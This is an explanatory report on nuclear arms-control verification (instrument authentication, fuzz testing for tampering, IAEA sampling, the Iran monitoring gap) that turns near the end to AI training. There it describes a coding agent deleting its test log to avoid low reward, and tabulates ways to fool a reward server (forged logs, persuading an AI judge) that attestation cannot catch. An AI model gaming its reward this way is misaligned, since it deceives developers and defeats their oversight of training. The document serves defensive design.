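The monitor authenticates an instrument by checking that it measures correctly, and the host certifies it by checking that it is safe to use near a warhead and leaks no secrets. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, describes both as making sure that the instrument does what the parties agreed and nothing else. Design choices such as simple circuits, few functions and complete documentation help with both.

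The two checks conflict because each party wants to do its own check last and in private. A host won't let an instrument near a warhead if the inspector has been alone with it since certification, and an inspector has little reason to trust an instrument that the host has just been alone with. Brotz therefore treats equipment as coming from whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from an ordinary supplier. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call certification a prime opportunity for tampering. They assume that a host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected, so sealing the instrument beforehand would not solve the problem.

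The host demands total confidence that no secrets will leak, while the monitor has to settle for "appropriate" confidence in the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues think this imbalance is smaller because either party can veto the design and because today's host will be the monitor at the next inspection. The second reason doesn't apply to the IAEA, since the states it inspects never inspect it.

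### From joint design to teardown

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets the host keep the last private look at the instrument in use and gives the monitor evidence from identical copies:

1. The parties design the instrument together. They document it in enough detail for an outsider to build another, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't understand.
2. They build several copies, and the host certifies them.
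3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any that remain go into storage as spares, under both parties' seals.
4. The monitor tests and dismantles the copies it took home and checks them against the documents.
5. Shortly before the inspection, the parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

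Random selection does not help if the host can swap a copy afterwards. The monitor must therefore watch the chosen copy until the measurement, and the others until they reach its laboratory. The host must guard the copies too, because a copy is no longer certified once the monitor has handled it in private.

The joint test in step 5 is difficult. A realistic test object would contain kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium and would have to stay in the host's building, so the host would probably know which object the instrument was measuring. A pulse generator could imitate the detector's signals instead, but this would leave the detector untested.

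The monitor would also like to open the copy that measured the warhead, but the host has reason to refuse because that copy has processed secret data. Designers try to remove this objection by making sure no component retains anything secret once the power is off.

### How many copies to open

Suppose the host supplies ten copies of an instrument, and the inspector uses one at random and dismantles the other nine. If the host has rigged one copy, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it and accepting a false result. Otherwise the inspector dismantles it and finds the rigging, provided that teardown reveals it. If the host rigs two or more, the inspector is certain to dismantle at least one of them, because only one copy is not dismantled.

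Opening nine instruments for every one used is expensive. If the host rigs r of N copies and the inspector opens d of those not in use, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and opens only clean ones is

P = (r / N) × C(N − r, d) / C(N − 1, d),

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. For ten copies, the host's best choices are:

| Copies opened | Number the host should rig | Chance of cheating undetected | Chance that the inspector opens a rigged copy |
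|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

Opening five copies limits the host's chance of success to 10%. Opening four more doesn't reduce that chance, but it raises the chance of catching the host from 50% to 90%. A host that must cheat at two inspections, each with ten new copies and nine of them opened, has a 1% chance of succeeding both times.

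These figures depend heavily on the quality of the teardown. If the host can hide the change inside a chip where no examination will find it, it can rig all ten copies and always succeed. If each teardown has an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing the change, a host that rigs all ten still escapes detection with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That estimate is optimistic for the inspector, because someone who overlooks a change in one copy will probably overlook it in eight identical ones. MacArthur and colleagues say that people often invoke random selection without understanding how it would work in practice.

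### The New START rules

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Vavrek and colleagues, its inspectors could make only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material. *New START annex inspections* required the inspecting side, if it supplied the detectors, to send them or copies 30 days ahead. The host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling the equipment with an inspector present, and it stored the equipment in its own facility between uses. It could also impound any item that it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection.

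If the host supplied the detectors, it first had to let the inspecting side buy or examine one of each model, and provide documents explaining how it worked. (START I, the treaty's predecessor, had a similar rule for detectors that inspectors brought, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*.) The inspecting side then had 30 days to say whether it agreed to the use of the host's detectors. The host next brought one to three sets to the inspectors' point of entry, where the inspecting side could partly dismantle them without causing damage, and seal them. At each inspection, the inspectors chose a set and had up to four hours to check it.

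These rules include weak forms of documentation, duplicates, selection and custody. The host chose which item to hand over for examination, so a clean sample was little evidence about the sets that inspectors would actually use. A detector with a hidden switch could also pass both the routine check and the test with a neutron source. The routine check required only that two readings of background radiation differ by no more than 30% of their average, and inspectors normally repeated the neutron test no more than once every two years.

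The rules are no longer in force. The United States accused Russia in January 2023 of refusing to allow inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in New START the next month (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*). The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a mutual limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen that November, but Kang reports only a promise of further dialogue (*Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*).

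### An Apple IIe as an inspection instrument

Teardown works best on hardware so simple that an inspector can tell what every part does. Earlier information barriers were more complicated, and one American design ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Others have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors, so neither party has to rely on the other's description of it.

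Kütt and Glaser argue that such a slow processor leaves little room for a hidden cheating program. They also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to help defeat a warhead instrument nobody had yet designed. This second argument applies only to chips that were made then. The 6502 is still in production, and a host might put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the known design under an X-ray microscope.

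The instrument's sodium-iodide crystal produces a pulse for each gamma ray it detects, and the height of the pulse depends on the ray's energy. The computer sorts 262,144 pulses into 256 channels, which takes two to three minutes, and merges the channels into 12 broad bands. It then compares the count Mᵢ in each band with the template's count Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the object has 10,300, that band adds 9 to the total. Random variation alone would typically add about 1. The parties would have to agree on the highest total that passes.

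In the laboratory, a cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium added for a fake. The totals from 150 measurements of each were clearly separate. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) applied the 12-band test to a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, which passed all 100 times. This is good evidence that the test accepts a genuine object, but not that it would reject a carefully made plutonium fake.

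Glaser and colleagues also propose storing the template on a punched card. The inspector records the card's hash when the parties first test the card against a genuine warhead, and checks at later inspections that the hash hasn't changed. The card includes 208 bits that the host chooses arbitrarily, so the inspector can't find the template by hashing plausible guesses. If the host later agrees to reveal part of the template, the parties can cover the card with a mask that exposes only certain holes.

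The instrument's simplicity limits what it can measure. The Apple records 256 channels, while the modern system that Kütt and Glaser used for comparison recorded 4,096. The modern system's spectrum was no sharper, because both systems used sodium iodide, which blurs the energies. But 256 channels would be too coarse for a high-resolution detector that can distinguish plutonium isotopes by their closely spaced gamma-ray energies. The Apple also takes 50 microseconds to process each pulse and misses any others that arrive in that time.

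### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

Another approach disguises the measurement before it reaches any electronics. It borrows from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a system that passes a beam of neutrons through the object and then through a filter whose composition only the host knows. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, so the detector measures the combined effect of the object and the filter. The inspector first measures a genuine warhead component, then leaves the filter in place and measures the candidate.

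If the genuine object has an amount n of some isotope in the beam, the candidate has m and the filter has f, the inspector can learn at most n + f and m + f. Their difference is n − m, which is zero if the objects match. The inspector doesn't learn n itself, but n + f is an upper limit on it, and a thin filter would make that limit fairly tight.

The researchers had no plutonium or uranium, so they used a cylinder with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten along the beam as the genuine object. With the filter in place, the beam passed through about 46 mm of molybdenum and 12 mm of tungsten. Fakes with equal amounts of the two metals, or with the proportions reversed, each failed after about five minutes of measurement. A box with the same thickness of each metal as the cylinder passed head-on but failed when the researchers turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. In a real inspection, the parties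 would choose the angles at random. The host would supply a new filter for each angle so that the inspector couldn't combine the measurements to work out the secret amounts.

Because the detector never receives the undisguised measurement, the host should object less to the inspector examining the detector afterwards. But the filter then needs protection, since a host that could change it between the two measurements could compensate for missing plutonium.

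The method also has physical limits. A warhead's conventional explosive might weaken the beam by a factor of about 1,000, so the host would have to remove the plutonium core first, under supervision. Nobody has yet ruled out that another combination of elements could imitate plutonium. An earlier zero-knowledge measurement by Philippe and colleagues protected secrets better, according to Engel and Danagoulian, but could not fully distinguish between isotopes. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018), Hecla and Danagoulian aimed to combine the strengths of the two methods, but they tested their design only in simulation.

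### Testing an instrument with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues look for tampering by checking whether the instrument's behaviour has changed. They adapt differential fuzz testing, a way of finding software faults by giving two versions of a program the same random inputs and comparing the results. The inspector runs the trusted instrument through a secret series of random settings before the host certifies it, then takes it back after the inspection and repeats the series. Radiation counts vary by chance, so the inspector checks whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

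The researchers measured a caesium source 100 times, for 30 seconds each, and then attacked their own instrument. They replaced functions in a software library that the measurement program used, so a hash of the program itself would not have changed. In one attack, the altered code added 10% to the gamma-ray counts between 2 and 3 p.m., the hour of the planned inspection. A warhead with a tenth of its nuclear material missing would then have looked complete. But the researchers had set the instrument's clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m. for the test, and 38 of the 100 repeated measurements triggered an alarm, compared with none on the untampered instrument.

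Another attack added or removed counts to bring the total close to the expected number. Changing the detector's settings changed the true total and exposed the tampering in 70 of the 100 measurements. For this test, the researchers had to double the alarm threshold, probably because the detector's response had drifted between runs. Even then, one untampered measurement triggered the alarm.

A hidden program with a rarer trigger could escape detection. If only one random setting in 1,000 activates it, 100 measurements would all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A program that acts only when it detects plutonium would not respond to a caesium source. Volkswagen's engine software similarly behaved differently during emissions tests. Inspectors might therefore need plutonium or uranium test sources, which are harder to use in the field. Malicious code could also delete itself after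 the inspection, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest also running the comparison before the inspection, if the treaty allows it.

### Why authentication is still unsolved

Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication "an open problem in arms control". Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier, and Glaser and colleagues know of no barrier that anyone has authenticated. In the closest case, the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

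One reason is that checking for hidden functions is much harder than checking for changes. Brotz explains that an inspector can compare installed software bit by bit with a trusted copy. But someone must first establish that the trusted copy does only what the parties agreed, and that every circuit matches its design. Such comparisons leave some doubt, and in many cases the tools for them don't exist yet. More informative measurements will also need more complex instruments than New START's neutron counters.

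The proposed solutions also conflict with each other. Fuzz testing needs settings to vary and detailed output to compare, but designers of warhead instruments deliberately leave out adjustable settings, and an information barrier typically reduces the output to between one and six bits. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes tracking warheads through encrypted records, which avoids measuring them but depends on the host's records being accurate.

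*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the instrument between the parties. The host would supply the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspector would write the software that runs on it. Each party would also supply its own unit to receive the non-secret result. The host would still have to check that the inspector's software leaks nothing. The inspector would have to check whether the host's hardware runs that software, which is the problem software attestation tries to solve.

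## Running inspections: declarations, sampling and unbroken records

Suppose an inspector finds the seal on a container intact and, using an instrument that both sides accept, measures 1.6 kilograms of plutonium inside. This result means little unless the inspector also knows how much the container should hold, how many other containers there are, and whether the operator borrowed this one from another plant for the day. The IAEA gets that information from a repeating cycle in which the state declares its material, inspectors check a sample of it, seals and cameras monitor it between visits, and the agency follows up on any discrepancies.

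### What the state declares

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the state's first report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the state must report any changes, such as receipts and shipments, within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The state also describes the design of each plant, and inspectors check that the plant matches the description.

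From time to time the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the total with the books. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

For example, a plant might start with 400 kg of plutonium, receive 1,000 kg, ship 950 kg and end with a measured 447 kg. Its records imply it should have 450 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, because powder collects in pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore estimates how large the gap could be by chance.

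If the standard deviation of that difference is 1.5 kg and the alarm threshold is three times that, or 4.5 kg, a loss of 8 kg will trigger the alarm about 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 kg, the threshold rises to 12 kg and the same loss triggers the alarm only about 16% of the time. Plants that process large amounts are therefore the hardest to check this way.

A host can also remove plutonium without changing the records, so the books still balance. Inspectors can then detect the loss only by measuring a container the plutonium was taken from.

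### Significant quantities and timeliness

The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
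|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound, 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| High-enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made the other parts of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly.

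An inspection has a timeliness goal as well as a quantity goal, because finding a diversion after the state has built a bomb is too late. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a review of how well such inspections have worked, says they are usually one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material. These intervals roughly match the longest times needed to convert plutonium compounds, irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, respectively, for use in a weapon. A monthly visit could still come too late for plutonium that is already metal. Baker also reports criticism that modern enrichment is faster than the intervals allow for, and that a weapon might need only a half to an eighth of a significant quantity.

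### How many containers to check

Suppose a store has 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. A host who wants 8 kg must empty five of them. The inspector picks n containers at random and wants a 90% chance of including at least one of the five.

Let N be the number of containers and D the number that the host has emptied. The host escapes if all D are among the N − n that the inspector leaves alone. The first empty container is among them with probability (N − n)/N, the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. If D is small compared with N − n, these fractions are nearly equal, so

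P(inspector misses all of them) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᴰ.

Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the inspector will accept, gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

With the figures above,

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)) = 100 × (1 − 0.631) ≈ 36.9,

which the inspector rounds up to 37. The exact calculation agrees, since 37 containers give a 90.7% chance and 36 give 89.9%.

The agency commonly uses three levels of assurance, 20%, 50% and 90%. In this store, the inspector would have to check 5, 13 and 37 containers to reach them, so going from 50% to 90% nearly triples the work. Baker says the IAEA aims for 90–95% for the most sensitive material. A bigger store needs a bigger sample, whereas the sample needed for an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the population. If the host emptied five containers out of 1,000, the inspector would have to check about 370 for 90% assurance.

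The host could instead take 80 grams from every container, which also adds up to 8 kg. Inspectors could then detect the theft by measuring any one container, but only with an instrument that can detect a 5% shortage. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find empty ones, and slower, more precise measurements of a few to find small shortages.

### When the check itself can miss

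The formula assumes that an inspector who measures an empty container always notices. If the measurement catches it only with probability p, each empty container escapes with probability of about 1 − p × n/N, and the required sample grows to

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)) / p.

| Chance that a check recognises an empty container | Containers to check for a 90% chance | Chance of detection if the inspector still checks 37 |
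|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 | 91% |
| 80% | 47 | 83% |
| 50% | 74 | 64% |
| 30% | More than the store contains | 45% |

In the last case, checking all 100 containers once gives only an 83% chance. Checking them again with the same instrument would help little if the host had used convincing dummies.

False alarms also become more likely as the sample grows. If each of 37 untouched containers had a 1% chance of failing the test, the inspector would get at least one false alarm in 31% of inspections. The IAEA may draw a further sample when it finds a defect, which helps distinguish a bad reading from a real loss.

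### Keeping the sample honest

Measuring 37 containers takes time, and a host who learns which ones the inspector has picked could replace any empty ones among them with full ones. Seals and cameras can guard against such swaps until the inspector reaches each container, and stop the host from presenting the same container twice. After the inspection, they preserve continuity of knowledge, so the next visit doesn't have to start with a new inventory. Where material is hard to measure again, as with fuel in a welded cask, the IAEA normally uses two independent containment or surveillance measures.

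The host should also be unable to predict inspections. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but the standard agreement also allows some inspections without notice. At fuel factories, the operator sends frequent declarations to a secure electronic mailbox, listing what has arrived and left. It must also keep certain material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors can then arrive on a random date and compare the plant with a declaration made before the operator knew they were coming. The IAEA can also inspect two plants at once to stop them lending each other material.

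Short notice also makes inspections harder for the host. According to a history of the negotiations quoted by Baker, states said they would struggle to arrange access to some buildings because even the officials escorting the inspectors might not normally be allowed in.

### What happens when something does not fit

When inspectors find a broken seal or a gap in a camera's pictures, the IAEA first asks the state for an explanation. It may then measure the material again or request a special inspection, which can go beyond the places inspectors routinely visit.

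If the inspectorate can't find an innocent explanation, it may classify the problem as an anomaly. Its list of possible anomalies includes tampering, refusal of access, and any inability to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". A state therefore can't avoid this classification by showing that the loss of information was someone else's fault.

The agency's secretariat draws a conclusion about each state every year. If a state also has an additional protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the agency may conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Its conclusions for other states are narrower. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan, which covers only items "to which safeguards had been applied". Serious cases go to the IAEA's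 Board of Governors, which represents member states and can refer a country to the UN Security Council.

### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, the IAEA inspected the facilities Iraq had declared, while Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon at secret facilities. Inspectors could not have found material in an undeclared building by checking more of the declared containers.

The weakness was in the agreement, which gave the agency little power to look for secret facilities and left inspectors almost no means of following up a suspicion. Baker reports the usual explanation, that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such facilities, but notes that experts offer little evidence for it.

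Governments responded with the additional protocol, whose standard text dates from 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect traces of uranium or plutonium. But Baker thinks the IAEA still learns of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence agencies.

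North Korea made a false declaration about known facilities. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Inspectors can detect this because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio of the two helps to date the separation. An operator who claims to have separated plutonium only once can't easily explain traces of different ages.

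The inspectors had caught the discrepancy, but diplomacy failed to resolve it. North Korea later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several years after that it had nuclear weapons.

### How often verification has missed a violation

Baker counts seven states that sought nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty. In every case except North Korea, comprehensive safeguards agreements alone failed to reveal the activity, which included secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and South Korean purchases abroad. The IAEA concluded that a building in Syria had very likely been a reactor, but by then Israel had bombed it.

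The record at declared sites is much better. Baker found no known attempt in about 50 years to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a comprehensive agreement. He also found no known major failure of the strongest system in each of three fields: IAEA safeguards with an additional protocol, the most closely inspected US–Russian treaties, and the test-ban monitoring network, which detected all six North Korean tests.

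But "no known failure" is weak evidence when there have been few attempts. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme under an additional protocol. The agency discovered undeclared nuclear activities there, helped by tips from other states. A system that catches only half of all violations would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt.

The count also leaves out any programme that stayed secret. Baker argues there are probably few of these, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to reveal it, and because new governments sometimes expose what their predecessors did. This argument is stronger for finished weapons than for abandoned research. The lack of attempts at declared sites may mean that inspections deter states, or it could equally mean that states preferred undeclared sites because nobody was watching them.

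### Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave the IAEA unusually wide access, including daily inspections, seals, cameras and other sensors. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN report based on interviews and UN documents, says Iran was still complying a year after the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran then exceeded the limit on enriched uranium in 2019, and later disabled monitoring cameras and subjected inspectors to invasive searches. CNN also quotes former officials who say the IAEA sometimes played down problems to avoid a confrontation.

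On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since. It allowed visits to some undamaged sites after a deal in September 2025, but stopped carrying out the deal when the UN reimposed sanctions that month. A second war began in February 2026.

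In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. In a confidential report on 13 November, the agency said it still did not know the new plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material", according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors can't account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

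The uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary plants could turn a compound of such uranium into weapon components in one to three weeks. Inspectors had not verified this stock for 17 months.

Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while the US president makes what it calls "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iran argues that the threat releases it from full monitoring, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. It also objects to a $20 million US reward for information on its nuclear work, which it says could tempt inspectors to spy.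 Iran's ambassador says that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran has long denied seeking a bomb.

According to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*, which covers the IAEA's June 2026 report, the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" but maintains that Iran can't suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The agency also says the agreement obliges Iran to provide a special report on its material and damaged plants after an attack. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story from November 2025, reports that Iran made any cooperation conditional on a decision by its national security council. In the November 2026 report, the agency's director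 general, Rafael Grossi, proposed a gradual return and said inspectors could resume at short notice.

Iran's fear has some basis. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings, although this doesn't show that inspectors helped choose the targets. A state that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, so its silence is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in peacetime. Even if Iran's motive is innocent, the uranium is still unaccounted for.

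### What a missing reading should mean

The agency noticed immediately that it had lost continuity of knowledge, but more than a year later it still couldn't recover the information. It can report a state and ask others to act, but Russia and China voted against the September referral, and either can veto action in the Security Council.

If Iran let inspectors in tomorrow, they could not reconstruct the monitoring records for the months they missed. They would have to find the uranium and measure it again, perhaps in collapsed tunnels. One significant quantity, roughly enough for a weapon, is about 42 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, or 9% of the stockpile. If war damage left a 10% uncertainty in the recovered total, inspectors could not rule out that Iran had kept that much.

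A monitor has to decide beforehand what it will conclude when a reading doesn't arrive. Baker describes the IAEA's principle as, in theory, treating a state as guilty until the agency has verified its innocence, although in practice the agency doesn't report every anomaly. It words its position on Iran more carefully, saying that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This withdraws its assurance without accusing Iran of building a bomb, which seems right when bombing, refusal and diversion would all leave the same gap in the record. But the agency's wording sets no limit on how long a gap can last before somebody must act, so governments have to settle that themselves.

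A developer training a coding agent faces a smaller version of this choice when an attempt ends without a test log. If the developer discards such attempts, an agent that is about to fail can avoid a low reward by deleting the log, and training may gradually favour attempts that leave no log over attempts that fail openly. Counting a missing log as a failure removes that advantage, but it also penalises some attempts whose log is missing only because the computer crashed.

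## Attesting the computer that calculates a reward

When a training program receives a reward from a grading server, it can't tell from the number which program calculated it. Someone who edits the grading program to give full marks can also edit it to report that it is the original, so the server's own word isn't enough. In remote attestation, a chip in the server signs a report on the software the server loaded, and somebody elsewhere checks the report before accepting the reward. An arms inspector whose software runs on the host country's hardware needs the same kind of check.

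### How measured boot works

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of firmware runs first and loads more firmware, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), which loads everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to a protected register before letting it run. Ordinary computers keep these registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an isolated part of the processor. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, give the rule for updating a register:

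new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the component),

where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. Software can ask the TPM to apply this rule, but it can't set the register directly or undo an update. Only a restart clears it.

A toy rule with small numbers shows the effect. Let the new value be the last three digits of 7 × old value + hash. Suppose a server loads its firmware, kernel, grading program and test suite, whose hashes are 12, 45, 31 and 8. The register goes

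0 → 12 → 129 → 934 → 546.

If someone edits the grading program and its hash becomes 32, the register ends at 553. If the server loads the tests before the grading program, the register ends at 408. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since replacing the tests with a file whose hash is 1 would return the edited server's register to 546. SHA-256 prevents this kind of substitution in practice.

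Hashing each component before it runs is essential. A malicious kernel can report false hashes for everything it loads later, but it can't remove its own hash, which is already in the register. Nothing hashes the first piece of firmware before it runs, so the verifier has to trust it.

Linux can continue measuring after start-up. It hashes each program and shared library as it loads them, writes the hash in a log and updates a register in the TPM. Programs don't always start in the same order, so the register has no single correct value. The verifier therefore recomputes the value from the log and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. If they match, nobody has altered the log, and the verifier can look up each entry in a list of approved hashes. Gedela and Yaswanth worked with a log of about 8,000 entries, typical of a desktop computer after a few hours. Their verifier also rejects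 logs with fewer than 500 entries, because a short log is a sign that someone has switched measuring off.

### Quotes and reference values

To check a server, the verifier sends it a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and its register values to produce a quote. The signing key never leaves the TPM, and a manufacturer's certificate links the key to a genuine chip, so software that imitates a TPM will fail the check.

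A valid signature shows that the register values are genuine, but the verifier also needs reference values, which are hashes of approved software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard division of roles. For a reward server, the chip maker would vouch for the chip, and the developer or an auditor would supply the reference values. The verifier would check the quote against both and report the result to the training program, which should ignore rewards from a server that fails.

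An attacker can also target the verifier's software through the evidence it reads. Existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each kind of chip, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that a bug in one plug-in can compromise the results for every kind of chip. They run each plug-in in a sandbox to limit the damage.

Reference values depend on human judgment. Someone has to read the grading program, approve it, compile it in a way that always produces the same file, and hash that file. If they overlook a backdoor, every later quote will still match the approved value.

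The quote must also be tied to the reward, or a host could present a quote from an honest server and then send a made-up reward. The server can include a hash of the test log and the reward in the quote. Alternatively, it can generate a signing key, put the public key's hash in one quote, and sign each reward with the private key, so that it doesn't need a new quote for every attempt.

### Trusted execution environments

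A TPM can report what a server loaded, but it doesn't protect the grading program from someone who takes over the operating system afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operating system cannot read or change. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers don't have to rewrite their software.

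In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's version. A small security processor on the chip gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key and never reveals that key to the host's software. The hardware detects attempts to swap or replay the virtual machine's memory, but the host can still switch the virtual machine off. The security processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the report containing that hash with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture.

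*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's longer chain of trust. The processor first produces a report with a message authentication code that only the same processor can check. An Intel program running in its own protected area checks the code and signs the quote. Another Intel program certifies the key that signed the quote, and Intel certifies the second program's key. A verifier anywhere can follow these certificates back to Intel.

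An AI judge, a language model that scores answers, usually needs a graphics chip as well as a processor. NVIDIA's H100 can sign a statement of its firmware and settings, and it can set up an encrypted link with a protected virtual machine. The verifier needs both this statement and the processor's quote, because a genuine processor could otherwise send the work to an unprotected graphics chip.

### Which changes show up in the quote

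Suppose a reward server runs in a protected virtual machine and measures its firmware, kernel, grading program and test suite. Each quote contains these measurements, the verifier's nonce, and a hash of the test log and reward.

| What happens | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the grading program to give full marks | The program's hash is not on the approved list |
| Someone swaps a test for an easier one | The test suite's hash is wrong |
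| The host sends yesterday's quote again | The nonce is wrong |
| The host changes the reward on its way to the training program | The reward doesn't match the hash in the quote |
| The approved grading program has a bug that gives an empty log full marks | Nothing wrong |
| The agent forges the log before the server receives it | Nothing wrong, because the hash of the forged log is correct |
| Someone changes the grading program in memory after it has loaded | Nothing wrong |
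| An answer persuades an AI judge to give it full marks | Nothing wrong, because the judge's weights are the approved ones |
| Another machine with approved software supplies the quote | Nothing wrong, unless the verifier can tell the machines apart |

The swapped test shows up only if the developer makes sure the server measures test files. Gedela and Yaswanth describe Linux's measurements as covering programs and shared libraries, but a Python test may just be a text file that the Python program reads.

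Gedela and Yaswanth built their system to detect cheating in online games. They tried five kinds of tampering 100 times each, including replaced programs, shortened logs and replayed quotes, and their server rejected all 500 attempts. Because these were scripted repeats, they show that the checks work reliably against those five methods but provide little evidence about others. In a separate test, the researchers used two methods to change the game's memory while it was running. Both worked, and neither affected the quote. A first check took 15 seconds and later ones about 3 seconds, so the system could check more often, but that would not reveal this kind of change.

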